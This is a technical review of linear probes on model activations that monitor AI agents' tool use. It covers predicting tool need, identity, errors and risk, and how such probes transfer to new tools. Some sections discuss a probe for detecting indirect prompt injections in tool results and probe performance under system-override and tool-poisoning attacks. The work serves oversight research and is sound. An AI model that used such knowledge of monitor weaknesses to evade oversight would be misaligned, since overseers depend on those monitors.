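Even a large dataset may contain few examples of the calls a monitor most needs to catch. In the data that Tatsat and Shater use, only 27 of the 968 distinct tools are medium-risk and 21 are high-risk. Their test set for GPT-OSS-20B has 987 steps that call a tool, of which 876 are low-risk, 42 medium-risk and 69 high-risk. That averages about one step per tool, which is far too few to check a separate probe for each. High-risk tools appear more often than low-risk ones, at about three steps each, but the high-risk tier is still small because it has so few tools.

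Tatsat and Shater's risk probe, which uses SAE features, classifies 90.3% of these steps correctly, while a rule that calls every step low-risk would get 88.8%. The probe is more useful than this 1.5-point difference suggests, because it identifies 71% of the high-risk steps and the rule identifies none. But it still misses 20 of the 69 high-risk steps and identifies only 24 of the 42 medium-risk steps (57%). With so few medium-risk examples, the 95% interval around that last figure is roughly 42 to 72%, so a developer who retrained the probe and saw a ten-point improvement could not tell whether it was real.

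Showing that a probe rarely misses dangerous calls takes even more data. Even if the probe catches every dangerous call in a test, the test must include about 300 of them to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. Developers can write artificial examples to reach that number, but these may give the probe another misleading cue.

### False alarms add up

Suppose a monitor runs 50 probes at every step, and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps. If their errors are independent, the chance that none of them flags a given harmless step is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. The monitor therefore flags about 39% of harmless steps. With 200 probes, it would flag 87%.

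Real probes on the same model probably make some of the same mistakes, which would lower the combined rate. It would stay at 1% if all 50 always erred on the same steps. If no two ever erred on the same step, it would reach 50%, which is higher than if they erred independently. The 1% figure is also optimistic for a single probe. Tatsat and Shater's tool-need probe raises a false alarm on 225 of 966 steps that need no tool, or 23%.

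Raising the thresholds reduces false alarms but makes the probes miss more of the steps they should flag. For the combined false-alarm rate to stay at 1%, each of 50 independent probes could flag only about one harmless step in 5,000. Confirming a rate that low would take around 15,000 harmless steps per probe, even if the probe flagged none of them.

For probes that read a finished call, a simpler solution is to run only the probe for the tool the model has chosen, which the software can identify by then. This brings the false-alarm rate back to 1%. At the decision point, the model hasn't named a tool yet, so a developer who wants the earlier warning has to run all 50 probes or train one that covers every tool.

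### Tools loaded during a run

Everything so far assumes that the developer knows the toolset when training the probe, but agents increasingly find their tools while running. With Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, a developer can register up to 10,000 tools without putting their definitions in the prompt. Claude starts with a search tool and perhaps a few commonly used tools. When it searches, the system returns up to five matches by default and inserts their definitions into the conversation. Anthropic turns tool search on by default, with some exceptions, in its software for building agents.

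A catalogue of 200 tools contains about 2.5 billion different sets of five, so nobody can train a probe on each. OpenAI's *Tool search* allows even more variation, because in one mode the developer's application performs the search and can return tools that were not in the original request. The complete catalogue may therefore not exist when somebody trains the probe.

Loading tools this way also changes the probe's input. If a user asks about the weather in Tokyo, the agent may first call the search tool and only then `get_weather`, so there are two decision points instead of one. The first counts as needing a tool only if the labeller treats a search as a tool call. The definition of `get_weather` also appears in the middle or at the end of the conversation. A probe for a fixed toolset was trained only with definitions near the start, so the activations may differ from those in its training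 data.

The error rate can also change, which may require a new threshold. In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, searching for tools raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%.

Anthropic also lets Claude write a program that calls tools in a loop, which removes some decision points. In Anthropic's example, a program looks up the expenses of 20 employees without going back to the model between calls. A probe can read the activations while the model writes the program, but there are no new activations before each call. There are fewer steps to label, but each label has to cover a whole program, which is as risky as the most dangerous call in it.

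Developers who use Claude or GPT through an ordinary API can't read the model's activations, so only the provider can run probes on it. The provider serves many customers, each with their own tools, and can't realistically train a probe for every toolset. A probe that can't handle unfamiliar tools is therefore of little use to the provider.

### Which targets scale

Probes for tool need scale best as tools are added. Their training examples don't have to cover every tool, and a new tool changes the labels only for requests the model can't handle without it. The company in the example needs at most 10 of these probes, however many tools it adds.

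Tool risk is nearly as easy to label, at least the way Tatsat and Shater do it. Someone assigns each tool to a risk tier once, and every step that calls the tool gets that label automatically, so 200 tools require 200 judgements. Developers can reuse those judgements across agents unless the same tool does more damage in one agent than in another. Finding enough high-risk steps is harder. If the tier depends only on the tool, software can look it up as soon as the model has written the call, so a probe is worth training only when the developer wants an earlier warning or the risk depends on the arguments.

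A probe that identifies which tool the agent is calling gets harder to maintain as tools are added, because each new tool needs its own probe output and training examples. Tools loaded during a run may have neither. Labeling each example is easy because the log records which tool the agent called, but collecting 50 examples of a rarely used tool may take months.

Call error takes the most work to label, because people or reliable tests have to establish which calls were right, and schema checks settle only the obvious cases. Using one call-error probe per agent would keep the number of probes at 10, but its training examples would still have to cover all 200 tools unless the model represents wrong calls similarly across tools.

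## The case that one probe carries over to new tools

A probe for tool need or call error predicts a property that can be defined without naming any tool. If a model represents that a task is beyond its unaided ability, or that a call is wrong, in much the same way whatever tools it has, a probe that reads this representation should also work on unfamiliar tools.

A simple model makes this more precise. Suppose the activation for a request that concerns tool k is

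h = a u + t_k

where a is a number for how much the request needs a tool, u is a direction common to all tools, and t_k is an offset peculiar to tool k. The probe's logit is then a(w·u) + w·t_k + b. Among requests about a single new tool, the offset is a uniform shift, which leaves their ranking intact, but the old threshold only works if w·t_k is close to its value for the training tools. In an agent with several tools, unequal offsets can also spoil the ranking.

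Training on many tools helps because it discourages differences in w·t_k between them, which only add errors if the tools are needed equally often. But the differences between fifteen tools span at most 14 directions, and activations have thousands. The L2 penalty removes w's component along many of the other directions, those in which the training activations never varied. A new tool's offset is therefore harmless if it lies entirely along such directions, but it can cause errors if it lies along a direction that happened to correlate with the label in training.

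### A tool-need probe for fifteen environments

Sun and colleagues built a benchmark called When2Tool, with 18 small environments that each have their own tasks. They sort the environments by why a model might need a tool:

- The computation is too large. These environments cover arithmetic, statistics, combinatorics, matrices and prime numbers.
- The model doesn't know the fact. These cover document search, historical dates, game rules, hashes and ciphers.
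- The procedure is too long to trace reliably. These cover list editing, calendar dates, code, meeting schedules and text patterns.

Each category also has one environment that chains three dependent calls and reuses the tools of a simpler environment. Tasks come in three levels of difficulty. Without tools, the six tested models solved on average 69% of the easy test tasks, 54% of the medium ones and 16% of the hard ones.

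The main probe uses 60 training tasks and 150 test tasks from each of the 15 environments without chains, for totals of 900 and 2,250. The training tasks are labelled by whether the model fails without tools. AUROC ranged from 0.89 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.96 for Qwen3-14B. This strong result shows that the probe handles new requests, but it doesn't show whether the probe handles new tools, because the test tasks come from the same 15 environments as the training tasks.

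The probe seems to detect more than difficulty. A probe that detected only difficulty should do badly when all the tasks are equally difficult, but among medium tasks alone the AUROC was still 0.83 to 0.91. The probe may still be recognising the environment, however. If a model usually fails at ciphers and usually succeeds at calendar dates, a probe can do well on medium tasks by telling ciphers from dates, which wouldn't help with a new tool.

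Sun and colleagues also trained a probe on Qwen3-4B to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, without using the model's actual failures as labels. At about 0.46 tool calls per task, the original probe gave 84.8% accuracy, and the difficulty probe gave 82.2% with slightly more calls. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out the original probe relying on surface cues. Many tasks in When2Tool contain such cues, since hard arithmetic involves trillion-scale numbers and hard lookups involve invented names such as "Taskforce Nimbus-73". A company whose ordinary requests are full of product codes might find that the probe triggers tool calls far too often.

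In the study's best-known result, steering with the probe cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. These are averages over six models at a threshold of 0.5, and the models differ widely. Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points of accuracy, while Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2. The results also depend on how well a model follows the steering sentence, which is separate from the probe's quality. Llama-3.3-70B made 4,377 calls without steering, 2,976 with steering at a threshold of 0.1, and 2,804 at 0.9. Most of the reduction therefore came from starting the reply with a prepared sentence, and little of it depended on the probe's prediction. This makes AUROC the better guide to whether the probe itself transfers.

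### New environments within a category

To test transfer, Sun and colleagues trained a probe on three of the five environments in each category and tested it on all five. A probe trained on arithmetic, statistics and combinatorics, for instance, would also be tested on matrix and prime-number tools that were absent from its training data. They report that its accuracy, plotted against the number of tool calls, closely follows that of the probe trained on every environment. They conclude that the probe learns general signals rather than environment-specific shortcuts.

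The result supports reuse less strongly than it seems to. The paper plots combined curves without separate scores for the two new environments, and three-fifths of the test tasks still come from environments in the training set. If steering with the probe lowered accuracy by 10 points on the new environments and not at all on the old ones, the combined curve would drop by only 4 points. Tasks in the new environments also need a tool for the same reason as those in the old ones. Training a probe on computation tasks and testing it on tasks that require facts the model doesn't know would be a much better test of whether one probe can work for any tool.

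An experiment without tools suggests what such a test might find. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained a probe on each of 25 reasoning tasks to separate "recovering" from "failed" states in a model's written reasoning, then tried each probe on the other 24 tasks. For both models, 587 of the 600 pairings scored above chance. But the average AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B was only 0.71 between tasks of the same type and 0.65 between types, and for Qwen-2.5-7B it was 0.67 and 0.62. Arithmetic was the most isolated type, with Llama probes trained on it scoring only 0.55 to 0.60 on the others. If probes for tool need transfer similarly, one trained on calculator use will detect the need to search better than chance, but not reliably.

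### From the benchmark to web search

Sun and colleagues also tried their method on six sets of factual questions from Search-o1, a framework for agents that search while they reason. They report up to 56% fewer searches with no loss of accuracy. The largest drop was on 2WikiMultihopQA, where searches fell from 670 to 297 and accuracy rose from 36.4% to 39.2%.

These savings come from a new probe trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half, so they are not evidence of transfer. The paper separately scores the original When2Tool probe on the same test questions without retraining it. All the figures are for Qwen3-4B.

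| Dataset | AUROC of the When2Tool probe | AUROC of a newly trained probe | Gain from retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 0.675 | 0.802 | +0.127 |
| HotpotQA | 0.742 | 0.798 | +0.056 |
| TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.835 | +0.048 |
| NQ | 0.731 | 0.746 | +0.015 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0 |
| MuSiQue | 0.695 | 0.640 | −0.055 |

The original probe scored 0.948 for this model on When2Tool but averages 0.74 on the six datasets here. The new probes average 0.77, so retraining recovers only about 0.03 of a loss of about 0.21. Most of the loss must have another cause, such as questions on which the need for a tool is harder to read from the activations. The gap between the old and new probes is largest on Bamboogle, but that result is the least reliable of the six because Bamboogle has only 63 test questions and the others have 250. On MuSiQue, the old probe did better than the new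 one.

The new probes had at most about 250 training examples each, and more examples might have widened the gap. But the small training sets probably aren't the main explanation, since 225 examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.926 on When2Tool with the same model.

This is the study's best evidence for reusing a tool-need probe. The old weights do nearly as well as new ones, even though the questions, the search tool and the surrounding agent are all different. But the new setting is still fairly similar to training, because one of the training environments already asked the model to look up facts with a search tool. Sun and colleagues also report only AUROC for the reused probe, so a developer can't tell from their results whether the old threshold would work or how many searches it would save.

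The three environments with chained calls have the same tools as their simpler counterparts, so reusing a probe should have been easiest there. Instead of trying this, the researchers trained a new probe on 180 chained tasks, with AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.97. They also don't report testing a probe across different system prompts. They wrote five prompts, ranging from "tool use is mandatory" to a ban on tools, but used them as competing ways to reduce calls.

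Retraining may also need so little labelled data that transfer matters less. With 90 labelled tasks, a tenth of the training set, the probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.81 on all six models. A developer who can make 90 tasks with known answers might prefer retraining to trusting a probe from another agent.

### When the tool isn't there

In all of these tests, the agent has a suitable tool. A probe that carries over to any toolset should also give a different output when none of the listed tools can help. This requires the activation at the end of the prompt to reflect the tool list as well as the request.

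Wu and colleagues tested this by keeping a request the same and deleting the tool it called for. They ran 15 such requests on each of three models, and in 35 of the 45 runs the model named another tool from the list. To predict the replacement, they compared the activation with a reference vector for each remaining tool, at the layer where this worked best. The activation from after the deletion gave the right tool in 16 of the 35 cases, and the one from before the deletion gave it in 8. Guessing would be right in two or three. So the activation changes with the available tools, in a way that partly predicts which tool the model will name.

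At least some of the information that a reusable probe would need is therefore present, but training on When2Tool doesn't reward a probe for using it, because the right tool is always available.

### Errors of a kind the probe hasn't seen

Yeats and colleagues make a similar case for call errors. They excluded four of their 18 models from the probe analysis for making too many mistakes. For most of the remaining 14, the probes' AUROC was above 0.80 at most layers. It tended to peak in the middle to late layers and was about 0.06 higher for models with 70 billion parameters than for those with around 8 billion.

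Part of this may already be a test on new tools. Every BFCL example comes with its own function definitions, so the training set contains many different functions, whereas an ordinary agent has one fixed list. A probe therefore can't gain much from learning any one function's name. But Yeats and colleagues split the calls only to give the training and test sets the same share of errors. They didn't separate the calls by function or report how many functions occur in both sets. An AUROC above 0.80 is decent evidence that the probe works on unfamiliar functions if the overlap is small, but familiar functions may have raised the score if the overlap is large.

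Yeats and colleagues explicitly tested whether their probes generalise across types of error. They trained probes on wrong values, missing arguments and syntax errors, then tested them on unnecessary calls, invented names and wrong types, and vice versa. Probes for many of the models scored above 0.75 in both directions, and those for the large models scored about 0.05 to 0.1 higher. Splitting the six types differently gave similar results. They take this as a sign that the probes have learned something about incorrect calls in general.

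These results are based on few errors. The published percentages for Qwen3-8B imply 84 errors. The first group of error types has 43, of which 41 are wrong values, and the second has 41, of which 31 are wrong types. For this model, then, the experiment mostly tests whether a probe trained on wrong values can detect wrong types. The strongest model, watt-tool-70B, made only 25 errors in the second group. With so few, the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.85 would run from about 0.75 to 0.95, so the advantage of large models is also uncertain.

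### A cue that could explain some of the transfer

The programming language of the function definitions could also produce transfer between error types. Of the 750 BFCL examples that each model answered, 600 are in Python, 100 in Java and 50 in JavaScript, and the models are far worse at the last two. Qwen3-8B gets about 96% of the Python calls right, but only 60% of the Java calls and 62% of the JavaScript ones. Java and JavaScript make up a fifth of the examples but account for 59 of its 84 errors.

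Consider a rule that gives every Java or JavaScript call a score of 1 and every Python call a score of 0. It flags 59 of the 84 wrong calls (70%) and 91 of the 666 correct ones (14%). For a score with only two values,

AUROC = (1 + share of wrong calls flagged − share of correct calls flagged)/2

which here is (1 + 0.70 − 0.14)/2, or 0.78. The same calculation for all 14 models gives values from 0.68 to 0.79. A probe that had learned nothing except to recognise Python would therefore come close to some of the reported scores.

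Such a probe would also pass the transfer test. However Qwen3-8B's errors divide between the languages, at least 39% of the errors in each group must come from Java or JavaScript, compared with 14% of the correct calls. A probe could learn the language cue from one group and apply it to the other.

The reported AUROCs are mostly higher than the rule's, so the probes have probably learned more than which language each example uses. But the right baseline for this experiment is around 0.7 to 0.8, not the 0.5 of random guessing. Repeating the analysis on only the 600 Python examples would show how much of the probes' performance remains, although Qwen3-8B has only 25 errors among them.

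A developer would also get many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 90% of errors, probes on the later layers of the 70-billion-parameter models flagged about 34% of correct calls, and those on the smaller models flagged 50 to 60%. These rates come from ordinary test calls, not from new types of error or new toolsets.

Yeats and colleagues acknowledge that BFCL's schemas are cleaner than those of real products and that they didn't test long conversations. They also didn't change the system prompt between training and testing. Work on tool selection suggests that clean benchmarks can make a probe look better than it would on real tools. *Looking Is Not Picking* (2026) trained a probe to predict wrong choices among confusable synthetic tools, and it reached AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.98 on two models. On more varied schemas from real tools, its advantage over a training-free score based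 on attention patterns shrank.

### A test on toolsets left out of training

A direct test has to leave an entire toolset out of the probe's training data. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test for a different target. Its probe predicts whether the latest tool result contains an indirect prompt injection, which is an instruction that an attacker hides in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page.

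They used AgentDojo, a benchmark with four simulated workplaces, each with its own tools and tasks. They trained on the messaging workplace (11 tools) and the office one (24 tools), and held out banking (11 tools) and travel (27 tools). Their strictest test combined the two held-out workplaces with system prompts and attacks that were also absent from training. Across eight models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the AUROC ranged from 0.93 to 0.98.

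A probe for GLM-5.2 trained on a single workplace, system prompt and attack reached 0.944 on the same test, against 0.949 with the full training set. If every toolset needed its own probe, the one trained on a single workplace should have done poorly.

Dong and colleagues chose the layer for each model by its score on the strict test, which slightly inflates the results. But the probes for Qwen3-8B also scored 0.965 on examples from two other benchmarks, again without retraining, so the choice of layer can't explain much of their performance.

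The test also changed less than "new system prompts and attacks" suggests. All four system prompts describe the same assistant working for the same employee at the same company, and differ only in a few lines of instructions. Two of the four new attacks reuse most of the wording of an attack in the training set. It is unclear from the tool counts whether some tools appear in more than one workplace.

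A more basic reservation is that what the probe detects may be unusually easy to transfer. A sentence that tells the assistant to send money elsewhere looks out of place in a bank statement, an email or a hotel review, and the probe can detect this without information about what any tool does. Whether a call is wrong depends much more on the tool. When Dong and colleagues changed the label on Qwen3-8B to whether the attack eventually succeeded, which depends on what the agent does next, AUROC on the held-out tests fell to between 0.83 and 0.89. Those scores are still good, but the drop fits the idea that probes transfer better when the label depends on the text given to the model than when it depends on the agent's later actions.

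### Call errors on the same benchmark

Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, also used AgentDojo, but trained their probes to predict whether the agent's next action would be wrong. They trained on runs without attacks and tested on held-out tasks from the same four workplaces, so the tools had already appeared in training.

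Even without attacks, the AUROC was only 0.62 to 0.70 across three models. It hardly changed, at 0.64 to 0.73, when tool results contained malicious instructions or the tools were poisoned. Only the system override condition clearly lowered the scores, to 0.62, 0.58 and 0.43. At 0.43, the probe ranked correct actions as slightly more suspicious than wrong ones.

This is poor support for a general call-error probe, but it doesn't show that new tools are the obstacle, since the probes were already weak on tools they had seen. Bhandari and Lingthep had only about 340 training steps per model, and in most cases they split these further by fitting a separate probe for each step of a task. Dong and colleagues found that small training sets make probes more likely to fit peculiarities of the training data. Bhandari and Lingthep's probes also read the final layer, which didn't give Yeats and colleagues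 their best results. They read it before the model had written the call, so there was no mistake yet to detect.

Bhandari and Lingthep tested a much simpler signal, the model's average uncertainty over the tokens of the call. Its AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.82, higher than the probe's in all twelve combinations of model and condition. Most of these differences were not statistically significant on their own, and the signal is only available once the call is complete. But it has no weights to fit, so a developer who adds a tool would at most need to adjust the threshold.

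## Ways to read tool choice without labels for each tool

A transferable probe for tool need or call error doesn't help with tool identity, because a tool-identity probe needs separate weights for each new tool. Researchers have found ways to get those weights, or to do without them, that need far fewer than 50 labelled examples per tool. Other methods make the remaining probes easier to refit. None of these methods requires a sparse autoencoder (SAE), so an SAE is worth using only if it improves on them as well as on full retraining.

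### Reading the tool's name off the output layer

A language model already contains a linear classifier with an output for every possible tool name. Its output layer has one row of weights, u, for each token in the vocabulary, and the model scores a candidate next token by

logit = u · norm(h)

where h is the activation at the last layer and norm rescales it. The simplest readout scores each tool by the row for the first token of its name and predicts the tool with the highest score. If a developer adds a tool called `forecast`, the row for "forecast" is already there, so the new tool needs no examples, labels or fitting. The method covers tool identity only.

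At the last layer, this readout just reproduces the model's own next-token prediction, restricted to the listed tools, so a developer learns nothing beyond what the model is about to write. To get an earlier warning, a developer can apply the same rows to activations from middle layers, a technique called the logit lens. Wu and colleagues tried it on two base models, which have had no training in following instructions. Their BFCL requests had about four candidate functions each, so random guessing would be right about 29% of the time. The last column shows a second readout, which compares the activation with averages from example requests.

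| Base model | Layer | Output rows | Example averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 | 35% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27 | 45% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33 (last) | 49% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 18 | 29% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 28 | 28% | 61% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 35 (last) | 62% | 62% |

At layer 28 of Qwen, the output rows still predict the right tool no better than guessing, although the activation has carried information about it since at least layer 18. This label-free readout therefore works only when it is almost too late to be useful. On Gemma, it starts working somewhat earlier.

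Steering helps explain this. In their revised paper, Wu and colleagues found that the choice depends mostly on the output row only at the last layer. They tried to switch the call for 210 ordered pairs of tools by steering along the direction from one tool's average activation to the other's, with and without the part lying along any listed tool's output row. At the last layer of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, removing that part cut the successful switches from 120 to 1. At layer 20, there were 91 either way. The middle layers evidently represent the preference for a tool along directions that the output rows don't capture.

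### Tool names that begin alike

The output-row readout can't distinguish between tools whose names start with the same token. Wu and colleagues' list of 15 tools includes `get_weather`, `get_stock_price`, `get_news` and `get_directions`. All four start with the token "get", so they share one output row and get the same score on every request. The readout can show only that the model is about to call one of the four.

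Such ties are common because developers often start tool names with a verb. Half of the 14 airline tools in tau-bench share their opening verb with another tool: two begin with `get_`, two with `search_` and three with `update_`.

Steering is much less reliable when tool names share a first token. In the eight instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters, pushing the activation towards a tool with a unique first token produced the complete name 71 to 99% of the time, but only 11 to 20% of the time for the four `get_` tools. The push affects only the first token, and after writing "get" the model usually completes the name some other way. When Wu and colleagues replaced all the names with labels from `tool_00` to `tool_14`, steering succeeded in at most 2 of 210 attempts on each of seven models, compared with 187 to 209 with readable names.

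A developer can break the ties by having the model score every candidate name in full, but this adds more than twice the prompt-processing time. Renaming the tools so that no two names start the same way adds no overhead at run time. On Gemma 3 4B, renaming raised the share of successful switches from 56% to 89%. The new names should be ordinary, because Qi and colleagues found that unfamiliar names make models choose the wrong tool much more often.

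### Averages of a few example requests

Wu and colleagues' main readout doesn't use the output layer. For each tool k, they collect two or three requests that call for it, record the activation just before the model writes the tool's name, and average:

m_k = (1/n) Σ h_i

They then predict the tool whose m_k has the highest cosine similarity to the activation for a new request. The method requires no fitting, so a new tool needs only two or three example requests and one pass of the model over each. These examples are still labels, since someone has to know which tool each request needs, but a developer can write them in a minute. When BFCL had no second example for a tool, Wu and colleagues used the tool's description in place of a request.

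The averages for existing tools change little when the list changes. When Wu and colleagues added or removed five tools, the average for each remaining tool had a cosine similarity of at least 0.94 to its old value. On 20 pairs per model, steering with the old averages worked about as well as steering with recomputed ones. They didn't test the readout this way, but the result suggests that a tool can be added without collecting new examples for the others.

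On BFCL, the averages identified the right tool for 61 to 82% of requests on four Gemma and Llama base models, while the same models wrote the right tool only 2 to 10% of the time. Wu and colleagues originally gave the first range as 69 to 82%. This suggests that pretraining alone teaches a model which tool a request calls for, and that later training teaches it to write the call.

I think the result supports a somewhat weaker claim. A small text encoder that received only the user's request, with no tool list and no activations from the language model, scored 81% with the same kind of averaging, so many BFCL requests may identify their tool by topic alone. Generation scores aren't always low either. Qwen 3 4B's base model wrote the right tool 58% of the time, and 80% when the prompt already contained the opening of a call. In instruction-tuned models, which are the ones developers use in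 agents, generation was more accurate than the readout. Those models wrote the right tool for 90 to 95% of requests, while the readout recovered it for only 53 to 74%.

Tool choice is harder to read when the tools are similar. On MetaTool, a benchmark that offers ten similar tools per request, averages of three examples per tool identified the right one 72% of the time on Gemma 3 4B, 43% on Qwen 3 4B and 77% on Llama 3.1 8B. The text encoder was right 75% of the time. A linear classifier fitted to the same examples did better than the averages on all three models, with 76%, 57% and 79%. Fitting weights therefore still helps when tools are similar, even with about 30 examples in total.

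The averages also give a partial signal of when the model will call the wrong tool. If an activation is almost equally close to two tools' averages, the model is more likely to name the wrong one. Across four models, the gap between the two highest similarities separated wrong tool choices from right ones with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78. The margin between the two highest-scoring first tokens, which requires no examples, reached only 0.56 to 0.61. Scoring the full names gave 0.54 to 0.88. Each model made only 13 to 61 errors, so these figures are rough. They also cover only wrong tools, so an agent that calls the right tool but books a table for the wrong time would go unnoticed.

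The readout is better suited to flagging a tool call for review than to overruling it. When Wu and colleagues replaced the model's choice with the readout's on twenty airline tasks with five models, the change in task success ranged from a loss of 30 percentage points to a gain of 5.

### Tools within one domain

Given the text encoder's score, a readout of tool identity may detect only the topic. The best evidence against this is Wu and colleagues' airline probe, which was right 61 to 89% of the time even though all its examples came from airline conversations.

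The environment has 14 tools, but the probe covers only those that each model called at least ten times, which makes the task easier. That leaves five to nine tools per model, so random guessing would be right 11 to 20% of the time. Always naming the most frequent tool might be right for as many as 57% of calls on some models. The probe is still at least 32 percentage points more accurate than that rule on every model.

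Wu and colleagues also found that a tool-identity probe can still work after every tool is renamed. They relabelled the tools `act_A` to `act_N` throughout each conversation, then shifted the labels by seven places so that every tool had a different one. They left descriptions and argument schemas unchanged. Probes trained under one labelling were right 57 to 89% of the time under the other, compared with 51 to 89% under the labelling they were trained on.

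This doesn't show whether a probe would still work if `get_weather` were renamed `forecast_lookup`. All the labels start with "act", so the probes probably couldn't learn anything from the upcoming first token. A probe trained with ordinary names may still rely on it. The experiment suggests that a developer could shuffle the tool names during training to keep the probe from depending on them, though each tool would still need its own labelled examples.

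### One direction for whether to call

The methods so far are about which tool the model picks. Gong, Han and colleagues (*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, 2026) instead looked for a single direction that controls whether the model calls any tool. This is the earlier question of whether the model will call a tool, not whether it should.

The researchers began with pairs of coding requests that differ in a single verb. Qwen3-8B usually calls its coding tool when asked to *write* a function, but answers in text when asked to *discuss* the same function. They kept 500 pairs in which changing the verb switched the model's first token between a marker that opens a tool call and ordinary text. The labels come from the model's behaviour, so nobody has to judge whether a tool was necessary.

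To find where the model holds this decision, they copied the activation from the "write" prompt into the run on the "discuss" prompt, one layer and position at a time. Copying it at layer 24, at the last token of the prompt, produced a call every time. They then computed the average difference at that point over 300 of the pairs:

μ = mean(h_write − h_discuss)

On the other 200 pairs, adding μ to the activation made the model call a tool every time, and subtracting it prevented every call.

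Gong and colleagues tested the same direction on tools they had not used to find it. For web search, database queries and email, adding or subtracting μ flipped the decision on all 100 held-out pairs per tool. Each new tool still needed some data, but only to adjust the length of μ, which they did using separate pairs from that domain. They kept the layout of the original system prompt in these tests.

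The next test also changed the prompt and used μ at its original length. The decisions came from telecom support conversations in τ²-Bench, with 16 to 43 tools and at least 5,000 tokens of context. Subtracting μ prevented 37% of the calls that Qwen3-8B would otherwise have made, and adding it produced a call on 70% of the turns where the model would have answered in text. Random vectors of the same length changed at most 1.5% of decisions, so the direction still affects decisions in this setting, though it no longer controls all of them.

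They also repeated the procedure on six other models, finding a new μ for each. The results were mostly similar, but on Granite-3.3-8B the direction flipped only 43% of decisions for the three new tools. When requests implied a need for a tool without using a command verb, subtracting μ prevented 36% of Granite's calls and 93% of Qwen3-8B's.

These tests all measure transfer by steering the model, so they don't show how accurate μ would be as a probe, where a developer would compute h·μ and compare it with a threshold. The need to adjust the length of μ means that the distance between calling and not calling varies from tool to tool, so a threshold set on one tool may work badly on another.

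Prompt changes can also alter the correct label. When Gong and colleagues removed the tool schemas but kept the instructions on how to write a call, the average probability of a call after a verb like *discuss* rose from 0.4% to 41%. A direction for whether the model will call a tool is useful only if it tracks such changes. This method also doesn't cover which tool the model calls, wrong arguments or risk.

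### A few neurons instead of the full activation

Another way to make a new probe easier to train is to give it fewer weights to fit. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind the PRISMS detector. Each of the thousands of neurons in a feed-forward block adds a fixed vector v to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's current activity a. Ke and colleagues rank all the neurons in a model by the average size of this contribution, |a|·‖v‖, once over the model's failures and once over its correct responses, and keep the top 3% from each ranking.

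They then fit a logistic regression on these neurons with an L1 penalty, λΣ|wᵢ|, instead of the usual λ‖w‖². The L1 penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, so the probe uses only a few neurons.

Ke and colleagues fit a separate probe for each of three failures on six models. Two of the failures concern whether a tool is needed, and the third is a type of tool-call error.

| Failure | Where the probe reads | AUROC across six models | Neurons used |
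|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a tool when none applies | End of the prompt | 0.91 to 1.00 | 2 to 16 |
| Not calling a tool that is needed | End of the prompt | 0.90 to 1.00 | 1 or 2 |
| Right tool, wrong argument values | The finished call | 0.86 to 0.90 | About 128 |

Ke and colleagues measured these scores on held-out prompts. They kept all runs of a prompt on the same side of the split, but the same tool could appear on both sides. Like Sun and colleagues' main result, these scores therefore don't show whether the probes work on new tools.

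The near-perfect scores for tool need may also reflect an easy task. Every prompt in the second row's data requires a tool, and no prompt in the first row's data has a suitable one, so each probe only has to detect whether the model is about to call a tool. The model may have largely decided that by the end of the prompt. There is some evidence that the probes detect more than upcoming calls. When Ke and colleagues used them to decide when to steer, unnecessary calls fell from 13.1% to 2.6%, while correct calls on prompts that required a tool rose from 68.9% to 83.1%. If the first probe had fired on every upcoming call, the steering would have suppressed the correct calls too.

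A random set of the same number of neurons, distributed over the layers in the same way, gave an AUROC within about 0.01 of the selected set's. The information seems to be available in many neurons. This is convenient for a developer who wants a small probe, but it gives no reason to expect the selected neurons to be more stable across toolsets.

Labeling each example takes no less work for a small probe than for a dense one. Ke and colleagues ran the model eight times on each prompt for the first two failures and sixteen times for the third, and they needed reference calls to find the wrong arguments. But if the same neurons still carry the signal in a new agent, refitting a small probe's two weights and constant should take far fewer examples than refitting a dense probe's 4,096 weights, though nobody has tested this.

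### Training on many toolsets at once

The wrong-argument probe also comes closest to *pooled training*, in which a developer fits one probe on examples from many toolsets, hoping it will work on a new one. Ke and colleagues took the tool calls for this probe from three public datasets, Glaive, ToolACE and xLAM. The AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90 shows that one probe can work on all three datasets together. They did not train on two of the datasets and test on the third, so the result does not show whether pooling helps with new tools.

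Healy and colleagues also did not test their classifier for five agents on toolsets left out of training. Dong and colleagues did, and pooling hardly helped their injection probe, though the probe had little room for improvement without it. Pooling might help more with call errors, where what counts as a mistake depends on the tool. This is still an open question, but researchers could answer it with existing datasets.

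### Probes built on demand

The last approach still involves rebuilding probes, but aims to make this take almost no effort. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) describes HARP, a system in which a language-model agent builds a probe whenever someone needs one. HARP uses a store of 26 million activations from about 3,900 ordinary documents. Each activation is saved with the text around the token it came from.

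Given an activation to interpret, the agent retrieves the most similar ones from the store and reads the text saved with them. If several of the passages are about music, say, it guesses that the activation represents music. It then takes a set of positive examples and a set of negative ones and computes

u = (mean of positives − mean of negatives)/‖mean of positives − mean of negatives‖

This u is a linear probe, computed by averaging instead of fitting. The agent removes the part of the activation that lies along u and searches again. If music no longer dominates the results, the agent accepts the probe and looks for the next concept. It can also write its own test sentences, such as ones that resemble the positives but lack the concept, and run them through the model to get activations.

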